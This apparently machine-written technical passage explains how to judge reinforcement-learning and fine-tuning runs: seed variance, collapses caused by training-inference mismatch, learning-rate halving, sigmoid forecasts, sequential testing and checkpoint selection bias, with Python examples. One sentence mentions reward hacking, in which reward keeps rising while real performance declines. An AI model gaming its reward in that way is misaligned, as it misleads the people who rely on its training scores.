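A merged model's score is relevant if the developer plans to release a merged model or finish with a low learning rate, but it may be too high if the developer will release the latest checkpoint as it is. The difference between a merged model from the end of a run and an ordinary checkpoint from the start also includes the benefit of merging, not just the benefit of training.

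### Repeating the whole run

Neither kind of averaging shows how a second run would have turned out, and runs can differ widely. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) studied an agent with 35 billion weights that operates websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. On a copy of a job site, the agent wrongly treated the filter for remote jobs as already on, so it never clicked the button. The researchers trained it to do so and tested it on 21 screens from fresh attempts. Before training, it clicked correctly 5 per cent of the time. Five training runs with different seeds (the numbers that start the software's random choices) gave success rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent.

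In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported 0 successes out of 14 and concluded that this kind of training couldn't fix the problem. They withdrew the claim after repeating the run. Training the agent to stop once it finished a task was far more reliable, with an average success rate of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.06 over five runs.

Sahu and Pandey then asked what such variation would mean for published results, which often come from a single run of each method. One team had reported an improvement of 7.7 points, or 0.077, on a different test of computer use. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt2$, or about 0.42. A true gain of 0.077 is less than a fifth of that, and if the scores were normally distributed, the worse method would score higher about 43 per cent of the time. Sahu and Pandey's own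 estimates range from 33 to 44 per cent, depending on the shape of the distribution.

This doesn't show that the published improvement is wrong. They didn't repeat that experiment, and the figure of 0.3 comes from the less reliable of their own tasks, where they measured single clicks instead of completed tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.06, as in the stopping task, the same calculation gives the wrong sign about 18 per cent of the time. The right figure for any other experiment depends on its own seed variance, and estimating that takes more than one run.

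The number of runs needed for each method, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, is roughly

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a standard deviation of 0.3 and a difference of 0.18, this gives 44 runs, close to the 46 that Sahu and Pandey calculate. For a difference of 0.077, it gives about 240. Showing that training has some effect can take far fewer runs. If an agent almost never clicks the button before training, a few runs that reach 80 per cent are convincing.

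Fixing the seed wouldn't have solved the problem. In a larger experiment, Sahu and Pandey collected three sets of training data and trained with eight seeds on each. On the job site, the choice of data accounted for 48 per cent of the variance and the seed for about 10 per cent. Much of the rest was variation that neither explained. One set-up, run twice without changes, gave 0.05 and then 0.86. With only three sets of data, the 48 per cent is a rough estimate, but the result suggests that repeats should use freshly collected data as well as new seeds.

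Across ten runs, the results seemed to fall into two groups, around 0.09 and 0.80, so an average near 0.5 would describe hardly any of them. A statistical test for two groups gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With so few runs, it is better to report every result than just the average.

### Dips and collapses

Sometimes a score falls much further than checkpoint noise can explain. The fall is a dip if the score returns to its former level within a few checkpoints. In a collapse, the run loses much of what it had gained and doesn't recover on its own.

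In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed training on purpose and recorded how long the score took to return to its previous range. Three RL methods, PPO, SAC and TD3, had performed about equally well on a simulated running task. When the researchers raised the learning rate sharply for a moment, training with PPO, the method from which GRPO developed, collapsed permanently, while SAC and TD3 kept working. A good score therefore doesn't show that a run can withstand a disturbance. They also point to the training of Google's language model PaLM, where developers had to return to earlier checkpoints after the run failed to recover.

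A developer can apply the same idea by setting the normal range in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the recent average. If scores have varied around 50 with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 43 deserves attention. The developer can then retest that checkpoint and see whether later scores return to the range. Even a recovery may be temporary, as it was in an RL run with a well-understood fault.

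### When two programs disagree about the same model

RL software usually runs the same model in two programs, an inference engine that writes answers quickly and a training engine that computes the updates. Both use identical weights and should give every token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly because computers round numbers and the two programs add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

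*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the disagreement on each token as

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is the text before it, and the two probabilities come from the training and inference engines. The average disagreement is tiny, but on some tokens it reaches about 1, which means that one program considers the token 2.7 times as likely as the other does. In one answer the inference engine wrote "The problem states that", while the training engine considered a colon and a new line more likely than "that".

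The answers used to compute an update come from a slightly different version of the model than the one in the training engine. The method for computing updates assumes that the two are the same, so some answers turn up more or less often than it predicts, and the update is slightly wrong. The next answers come from the altered weights, and the errors can build up over hundreds of steps. The update can also fail to have its intended effect. In a test on maths problems, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update.

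Many other faults can ruin an RL run, so to isolate the effect of rounding, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that does its arithmetic exactly as the training engine does. They then trained a model with 30 billion weights twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard inference engine. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The arithmetic mismatch between vLLM and the training engine was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding alone can cause a collapse.

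The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. In one vLLM run, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610, and was close to zero by step 1,665. Someone who looked only at the recovery could have mistaken the first fall for a temporary dip. A common warning signal, an estimate of how far each update moves the model, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps. Repeats with two more seeds led to the same conclusion, though all the experiments used maths problems.

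Unlike the declines that reward hacking causes, where the reward itself may keep rising, this kind of collapse is visible in the training reward.

### Lowering the learning rate

VeXact removes the mismatch but loses some speed. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make the mismatch harmless instead. When they trained a model of 4 billion weights at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the mismatch and the size of the gradient grew together, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. At $10^{-7}$ the run stayed stable far longer. Its accuracy rose sharply around step 1,500 instead of climbing steadily and then collapsing, so the lower rate did not simply slow the same run down.

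One proposed explanation for why lowering the learning rate helps is that the benefit of an update grows in proportion to the rate, while the damage from noise grows with the square of the rate. Suppose an update has a benefit of 1.0 and does damage of 1.2, making the model worse by 0.2. Halving the learning rate reduces the benefit to 0.5 and the damage to 0.3, so the model improves by 0.2. However, a lower rate slows progress early in training, when there is little noise and a high rate is safe.

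Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the higher rate at first, then halved it at regular intervals until it reached a tenth of its original value. They based the interval on the length of the model's answers, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Rounding errors can build up more in longer answers. They prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, although the actual error may grow less.

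For the model with 4 billion weights, the jump came at about step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. For a model with 8 billion weights, the jump came at about step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked better than every 100 or 204. The recommended interval, based on these results, is 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. The multiplier comes from a few trials on two models of the same family, so it is only a starting point for other developers.

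Other remedies gave mixed results. One is to give less weight to tokens on which the two programs disagree, or to discard them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most versions of this remedy only postponed the collapse, but one that capped the correction for each token prevented it. In the VeXact experiments, the same kind of cap, combined with discarding whole answers that showed too much disagreement, almost matched the run with no mismatch. Switching to a number format with finer rounding didn't prevent the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' test.

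Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is an optimization problem and not merely one of numerical precision. In the VeXact experiments, removing the rounding differences was enough to keep training stable, so precision matters too. The two findings are compatible if a collapse needs both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it.

After a developer halves the learning rate several times, the weights hardly move between checkpoints, so the scores would stay level for a while even if training had stopped helping or was slowly making the model worse. Ten level scores at a tenth of the original learning rate are therefore weaker evidence of a stable gain than ten at the full rate.

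## Comparing the start with the end, and using the whole curve

Comparing the initial and final models' scores on a specified test can show whether the final model is better on that test. The developer has to allow for measurement error and, if the conclusion is about the training method, for variation between runs. But two scores can't show whether the gain was stable, when it appeared or what further training would do.

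### What two checkpoints can establish

Suppose a model's accuracy on 500 questions rises from 50 per cent before training to 56 per cent after 1,000 steps. If each checkpoint answers every question once, the standard error of the paired difference is about 2.2 points, so the gain is 2.7 standard errors. This is good evidence that the final checkpoint is better than the initial one on questions of this kind. A developer choosing between these two checkpoints on this test doesn't need the scores from the steps in between.

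The claim that about 1,000 steps of this run improve the model is broader, because the score might have been different at step 950 or 1,050. If changes in the weights make the scores of nearby checkpoints vary by 1.5 points, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{2.2^2+1.5^2}$, or 2.7 points. This variation affects only the final score, because the initial model is always the same. A gain of 6 points is still more than twice the standard error.

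A claim about the training method requires more runs, but only two checkpoints from each. If three runs gain 6, 4 and 7 points, the mean gain is 5.7 with a standard error of 0.9. With only three runs, the 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 1.9 to 9.5 points. The method probably helps on these questions, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

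### Four ways to get from 50 to 56

The four invented runs below have identical endpoints. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Run | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 50 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 56 |
| Peak and fall | 50 | 53 | 56 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
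| Late jump | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Fluctuation | 50 | 55 | 51 | 57 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 51 | 57 | 50 | 56 |

Four numbers can summarise each trajectory. The net change is the last score minus the first. The slope is that of the straight line that minimises the sum of squared distances to all 11 scores. The peak is the highest score, and the drop from peak is the peak minus the last score.

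| Run | Net change | Slope per 100 steps | Peak | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 6 | 0.60 | 56 | 0 |
| Peak and fall | 6 | 0.52 | 62 | 6 |
| Late jump | 6 | 0.49 | 56 | 0 |
| Fluctuation | 6 | 0.18 | 57 | 1 |

The drop from peak identifies the second run, which lost half of its gain. The slope over the whole run doesn't show this loss, because the rise and fall largely cancel out. A line fitted to only the last six checkpoints has a slope of −1.2 points per 100 steps, which is a good reason to find out what went wrong before extending the run. Peaks and drops can mislead when scores are noisy, because the highest of several scores is usually high partly by chance, and even a level run will appear to have fallen from it.

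The steady rise and the late jump have the same peak and drop and similar slopes. They differ in the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints, which is 0.6 points in the steady rise and 6 in the late jump. The developer of the second run should look at what happened between steps 800 and 900, since the model may have learned something or somebody may have changed the grader. Only two checkpoints support the new level, so it is too early to call it stable.

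In the last run, the net change of 6 points depends on where the run stopped. If it had stopped at step 900, the change would have been zero. A line fitted to all 11 scores rises by 1.8 points over the run, with a standard error of 3.1 based on the scatter around the line, so the scores provide no real evidence of a trend.

In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk at a 2024 workshop on learning dynamics, Chen described two cases where researchers could draw the wrong conclusion by looking only at the end of training. In one, a feature that researchers often use to interpret language models seems unrelated to performance in the finished model, yet it affects how the model learns early in training. In the other, the endpoint is theoretical: the best model that the training objective allows, which is very different from the model that training produces. Following the model's progress on separate parts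 of the training data explained the difference. Chen picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

### Fitting a straight line

Intermediate checkpoints can also give a more precise estimate of the net change. Suppose the true score rises in a straight line, and each of 11 equally spaced scores has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the first and last scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, so its standard error is $1.41\sigma$.

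To work out the error of the fitted line, number the checkpoints from −5 to 5. The slope per interval is then

$$b = \frac{5(y_5-y_{-5})+4(y_4-y_{-4})+3(y_3-y_{-3})+2(y_2-y_{-2})+(y_1-y_{-1})}{110}$$

The line therefore combines five comparisons instead of one, giving more weight to those between checkpoints that are further apart. The variance of $b$ is $\sigma^2/110$. There are ten intervals, so the estimated total change is $10b$, with a standard error of $10\sigma/\sqrt{110}$, or $0.95\sigma$. This standard error is a third smaller than the one from comparing only the endpoints.

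Correlated noise can remove this advantage, because the extra comparisons then partly repeat the same errors. In the following calculation, the correlation again decays geometrically with the distance between checkpoints.

| Correlation between neighbours | Standard error from endpoints | Standard error from fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 0.95σ |
| 0.5 | 1.41σ | 1.34σ |
| 0.9 | 1.14σ | 1.22σ |

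At 0.5 the line is barely better than the endpoints, and at 0.9 it is slightly worse. Ordinary regression software assumes independence, so it reports an error that is too small in both cases.

A straight line fitted to the scores can also misstate the gain if the curve bends. If a run starts at 50 and approaches 56, halving the remaining gap at every checkpoint, it scores 50, 53, 54.5 and so on. The true change is 6.0 points, but a line fitted to perfect measurements gives 4.4, and more testing won't correct the error. When scores are noisy, the line may still be better than subtracting the first score from the last, because an estimate that is consistently 1.6 points too low can be closer on average than one that varies widely. In this example, the line has the smaller typical error only if $\sigma$ is more than about 1.6 points.

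If the noise comes only from measurement, a developer can estimate the net change more efficiently by repeating tests on just the first and last checkpoints. With 11 tests, running five on the first and six on the last gives a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{1/5+1/6}$, or $0.61\sigma$, whatever shape the curve has. Testing the checkpoints in between is worthwhile when nearby checkpoints really differ, or when the developer wants to know what happened along the way.

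### Fitting a curve that levels off

Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so no straight line can describe a run forever. Khatri and colleagues fitted their RL runs with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used so far, in hours of work by one graphics processor (GPU-hours), and $R_C$ is the validation score at that point. $R_0$ is the initial score and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises.

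For ScaleRL, the training recipe the team recommends, the fitted values were $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With these values, the model achieves half of its eventual gain after 2,542 GPU-hours, 79 per cent after twice as long and 93 per cent after four times as long.

To find these values, the team tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 and 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$, fitted $B$ for each combination, and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training questions, because the score climbs almost in a straight line before it starts to follow the sigmoid.

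In the largest test, the team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours and predicted the second half of the run from the first. The sigmoid put the ceiling at 0.645, and the observed score levelled off near 0.65. They also tried a power law, the form that researchers usually fit to the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text:

$$R_C = A - \frac{D}{C^B}$$

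When the team fitted the power law to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it late in the run, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours.

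This follows from the two formulas. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, $1/(1+u)$, with $u=(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, is close to $1-u$, so the sigmoid is approximately a power law. In this run $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 10,900 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours $u$ is 0.08, and the approximation is good. At 5,000 GPU-hours $u$ is 3.8, so the sigmoid has made 21 per cent of its gain while the matching power law is far below the starting score. A power law fitted to both the early and late points has to level off much more slowly, which raises its ceiling.

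The sigmoid's success is impressive, but the test was easier than the doubling of the run suggests. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93 per cent of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. In the team's smaller experiments, which used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict scores at 16,000, the figures for ScaleRL are 90 and 97 per cent. In these tests the curve had already begun to flatten when the sigmoid was used to predict where it would settle, so they don't show that the sigmoid could do the same from the first quarter of the rise.

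Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the team treats differences of up to 0.02 as noise. That margin comes from only three runs of an unusually stable recipe, so it may be too narrow for other recipes.

### Early leaders that finish lower

Fitting the curve can be useful even when the forecast is imprecise, because it separates how quickly a method improves from the score at which it levels off. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but $C_{\text{mid}}$ rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. If both runs started from a score of 0.40, the fitted curves would cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours, so comparing endpoints would favour the shorter limit at 16,000 GPU-hours and the longer one at 50,000.

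*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal in supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on 1,000 worked solutions averaged 74.1 points on six maths benchmarks after 2.3 exaFLOPs of computing (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), then stopped improving. With 889,000 solutions, the model needed 174.6 exaFLOPs to reach the same score but then improved to 77.3.

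They then used the sigmoid to estimate the highest score the models could reach with RL. The estimated ceiling was 80.7 when RL started after a short period of SFT on the large dataset, and 84.0 after ten times as much SFT. These are extrapolations, but more SFT before RL also led to a higher measured score in a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B. Its best score within 200 steps of RL was 65.5 when they switched to RL early and 70.4 when they waited until SFT had levelled off.

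### Two forms that fit equally well

A run provides little evidence about its ceiling until it begins to level off. The next table compares two invented sigmoids that both start at 30 per cent. One has a ceiling of 40 per cent and a $B$ of 2, and the other has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a $B$ of 1.33. Both are now at 35 per cent and rising at the same rate.

| Computing used | Score if the ceiling is 40 | Score if the ceiling is 50 |
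|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present amount | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Half | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| The present amount | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Twice | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Four times | 39.4 | 43.6 |

So far the curves have stayed within half a point of each other, which is less than the noise in most tests. After four times as much compute, they differ by more than 4 points.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their RL runs ended well before levelling off, so they gave up on estimating a ceiling and fitted a log-linear curve, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. Such a curve can't hold indefinitely because it has no ceiling, but it shows how quickly a run improves over the range measured. That was enough to establish that models with more initial training on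 chess games improved faster under RL.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested sigmoid and log-linear curves as forecasts. They trained a model with 14 billion weights in two separate runs, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation.

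Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and sigmoid curves fitted about equally well. Across five benchmarks and two runs, their $R^2$ values (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) never differed by more than 0.04, and the log-linear curve fitted slightly better in three of the ten cases. After step 200, their forecasts diverged. The maths run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The run with added coding problems levelled off, so the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its scores on most benchmarks, while the log-linear curve predicted scores that were increasingly too high.

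Both runs used the same model and method, and the quality of the fit at step 200 did not reliably indicate which forecast to believe. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of RL, both forms are good approximations over a short enough stretch of training. We should therefore expect a close fit over a short range whichever form is right.

The forecasts were better on maths benchmarks than on coding and planning, where scores moved less regularly. Khatri and colleagues had fitted scores on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions, which are easier to forecast. A forecast that works for the validation score may not work for a test of something else.

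The data barely determined some of the fitted ceilings. For the run with coding problems, the sigmoid's ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 48.5 per cent when the researchers measured computing in GPU-hours and 38.0 per cent when they measured it in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7 per cent at step 200, so the first fit implied that it could gain about 12 more points and the second about one. The two ceilings would have been equal if the logarithms of GPU-hours and training steps had been related by an exact straight line. The relationship was close to that, but the small departure moved the ceiling by 10 points.

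On the same test, the best-fitting sigmoid for the maths run had a ceiling of 100 per cent and reached half the gain after about 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the researchers had used for the fit. They describe this midpoint as weakly identified, meaning that very different values would fit the data almost as well.

### Runs that don't follow the curve

A sigmoid with a positive $B$ and a ceiling above the starting score always rises, so it cannot describe a run that peaks and then falls. Forecasting with it means assuming that training will stay stable.

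Many of the runs by Khatri and colleagues became unstable or lost performance. Their baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of GRPO after about 6,000. Some runs with another method, GSPO, suddenly lost performance partway through. The team could recover the model with 8 billion weights by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but on a larger model the instability returned even after repeated restarts.

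The team claims predictability only for stable recipes. That restriction is sensible, but a developer who fits a curve at 3,000 GPU-hours can't yet tell whether the run will stay stable. The run with mismatched arithmetic improved until step 280 and then collapsed, so a curve fitted at step 250 would have given a forecast that looked reasonable.

The truncation rate, which is the share of answers the software cuts off for being too long, can also give some warning. Khatri and colleagues found that instability often came with truncation. When 10 to 15 per cent of answers were truncated, training typically deteriorated and didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-weight model, the rate stayed below 5 per cent for more than nine tenths of training. A developer should plot the truncation rate beside the score and distrust a forecast if the rate is climbing, though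 training can still collapse for other reasons when the rate is low.

Even without a collapse, an erratic run is harder to forecast. Ding and colleagues found that scores under SRFT, a method that combines SFT and RL in the same updates, fluctuated with a standard deviation 2.6 times that of a stable RL run. To estimate a trend with the same precision, a developer would need nearly seven times as many independent checkpoints ($2.6^2 \approx 6.8$).

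### Testing a forecast on the run itself

A developer can test a forecast before relying on it by fitting both forms to the first half of the run and comparing their predictions with the second half. In the Python code below, the NumPy arrays `C` and `R` hold the compute used and the score (between 0 and 1) at each checkpoint after the start, and `R0` is the initial score.

```python
import numpy as np
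from scipy.optimize import curve_fit

def sigmoid(C, A, B, C_mid):
    return R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C) ** B)

h = len(C) // 2
guess = [(R0 + 1) / 2, 1, np.median(C[:h])]
p, _ = curve_fit(sigmoid, C[:h], R[:h], p0=guess,
                 bounds=([R0, 0, 0], [1, 10, np.inf]))
slope, level = np.polyfit(np.log(C[:h]), R[:h], 1)

error_sigmoid = R[h:] - sigmoid(C[h:], *p)
error_loglinear = R[h:] - (level + slope * np.log(C[h:]))
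```

If the errors are scattered around zero and no larger than the usual checkpoint noise, that form has passed the test. If they are nearly all negative and growing, the run is levelling off sooner than predicted. The developer can then fit both forms to the whole run and extend them to the planned length. Suppose the present score is 56 per cent and the forecasts for twice as much training are 57 and 61 per cent. The true uncertainty is at least as wide as that gap, because both forms could be wrong. If a 1-point gain wouldn't justify the cost of the full run, it makes sense to train a little longer and refit the curves before committing to it.

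This check covers only a doubling of compute, because only the second half of the run is available to test against. It does not support a forecast for a run ten times as long.

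## Repeated testing and choosing the best checkpoint

A developer who tests a checkpoint every 100 steps gets ten scores from a run of 1,000 steps, and so has ten chances to get a good one by luck. This can lead to two different errors. One is to compare each new checkpoint with the starting model and declare success the first time the difference is significant, which makes a run with no gain more likely to pass for a good one. The other is to pick the highest-scoring checkpoint after the run ends and report its score as the model's accuracy, which exaggerates the gain even if the model really improved.

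### Stopping at the first good result

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin 10,000 times. In each simulation they tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. At least one of the five tests was significant in 16.5 per cent of the simulations. Stopping at the first significant result would therefore have produced more than three times the intended rate of false positives.

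Five tests on separate sets of tosses would have produced at least one false positive in about $1-0.95^5$, or 23 per cent, of cases. The rate is lower here because later tests include the earlier tosses. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads 15 times in the first 20 tosses and 104 times in all 200. The z-score is 2.2 after 20 tosses, which is above the threshold of 1.96, but only 0.6 after 200. Someone who had planned a single test after all 200 tosses would have correctly found no significant evidence of bias.

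The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5 per cent between them. With five tests, for example, each has to meet a 1 per cent standard. Group sequential designs, common in clinical trials, allow for the overlap between looks and can use less strict thresholds. But Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, point out that these designs need a rigid schedule of looks.

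### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

An e-process is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair. It is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process when the experimenter stops is at most 1, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

To build one, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 pound and bets all of it on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails. The money on the winning side doubles and the rest is lost. Before toss $t$, the gambler puts a share $q_t$ on heads, based on the number of heads so far, $h$:

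$$q_t = \frac{h+\tfrac{1}{2}}{t}$$

Heads multiplies the gambler's money by $2q_t$, and tails multiplies it by $2(1-q_t)$. With a fair coin, these multipliers average 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money, no matter how they choose when to stop. With a coin that favours heads, $q_t$ rises and the money tends to grow.

The experimenter declares the coin biased once the gambler's money reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 pounds for a 5 per cent error rate. To see why this works, let $p$ be the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 pounds with a fair coin. A gambler who stops on reaching that sum ends with at least $20p$ pounds on average. The average can't exceed 1 pound, so $p$ is at most 1/20. This argument holds for any number of looks, so the experimenter can look after every toss.

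After each of seven heads in a row, the money stands at 1, 1.50, 2.50, 4.38, 7.88, 14.44 and 26.81 pounds, so the seventh head is enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. In a simulation by Polson and Zantedeschi, an e-process of this kind wrongly rejected that hypothesis 3.1 per cent of the time.

An e-process has the disadvantage of needing stronger evidence than an ordinary test. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, which an ordinary test would call significant, the gambler has only 2.40 pounds. Holmes and Walker compared the two approaches on a test of whether an average is above zero. At one size of true effect, the ordinary test detected it 90 per cent of the time and a typical e-process 44 per cent. The gap may be smaller in other cases, because this is a single example and Holmes and Walker were promoting a rival method. Their method calculates how likely the planned final test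 is to reject the hypothesis. It detected the effect 91 per cent of the time with a maximum sample about 2 per cent larger, but it requires a planned final sample size.

### From coin tosses to checkpoints

Testing checkpoints during training differs from tossing a coin repeatedly, because the model changes between tests and developers usually test every checkpoint on the same questions rather than new ones.

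A developer can adapt the bet by treating each question that only one of the two models gets right as a toss, with heads if that model is the later checkpoint and tails if it is the starting model. The gambler never puts more than half the money on tails. If each look uses new questions and the gambler's money carries over from one checkpoint to the next, reaching 20 pounds is evidence that at least one checkpoint was better than the starting model. It doesn't show which one, and the latest checkpoint may already have lost the gain.

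To draw a conclusion about one checkpoint, the developer has to start again with 1 pound and test that checkpoint alone on new questions. The developer can stop as soon as the money reaches 20 pounds. Testing ten checkpoints this way creates ten chances for a lucky result, so the target should rise to 200 pounds to keep the total risk at 5 per cent.

Reusing the questions invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a checkpoint is no better than the starting model but wins by luck on all four questions where they differ, which would happen one time in 16 if the two were equally good. The gambler now has 4.38 pounds. If the next checkpoint gives the same answers and the developer counts the four wins again, the gambler has seen eight heads in a row and has 50 pounds, but there is no new evidence. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, add that picking the best of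 several candidates before testing it also invalidates the guarantee.

Few developers have enough questions to use a new set each time they test the model. They can monitor training with the intermediate scores and reserve a separate set of questions for a single comparison that they specify in advance, such as the last checkpoint against the first.

### The highest of ten scores

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest error is below $x\sigma$ only if all ten are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single one is. If $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, the expected value of the highest error, in units of $\sigma$, is

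$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx = 1.54$$

If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, the checkpoint with the highest score appears 2.3 points better than it is. This overestimate is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. It grows with the number of checkpoints, but slowly:

| Number of equally good checkpoints | Expected overestimate of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
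| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

Testing 10 checkpoints instead of 30 reduces the bias by a quarter, while using four times as many questions halves it. Errors that all the checkpoints share don't affect which one comes first. For example, if a test happens to contain hard questions, all ten scores may fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the bias for ten checkpoints is $1.54\sigma\sqrt{0.5}$, or $1.09\sigma$.

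Checkpoints usually do differ in quality, and choosing the one with the highest score is then reasonable, although its score is still too high. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies, $e$ that of the independent errors, and $\kappa$ the number from the table. The expected leads of the chosen checkpoint over the average one are

$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}$$

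With ten checkpoints, $s=1$ and $e=1.5$, the chosen checkpoint scores 2.8 points above average but is really 0.9 points better, less than a third of the apparent gain.

### Choosing a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning

The value of this gain depends on what the developer would have done otherwise, which is often to keep the last checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested this on 75 SFT runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Most runs lasted about 250 steps, with a checkpoint every 25. In the typical run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, so choosing well seemed to offer a large gain.

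To measure selection bias, researchers split each test in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored it on both. On the half used to choose it, the chosen checkpoint beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points. On the other half, its lead was only 0.05 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from judging the checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it.

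A developer can run the same check in a few lines of Python. `R` is a NumPy array with one row per checkpoint, in order, and one column per question.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
N = R.shape[1]
seen, unseen = [], []
for _ in range(200):
    order = rng.permutation(N)
    a, b = order[:N // 2], order[N // 2:]
    best = R[:, a].mean(axis=1).argmax()
    lead = R[best] - R[-1]            # lead over the last checkpoint
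    seen.append(lead[a].mean())
    unseen.append(lead[b].mean())

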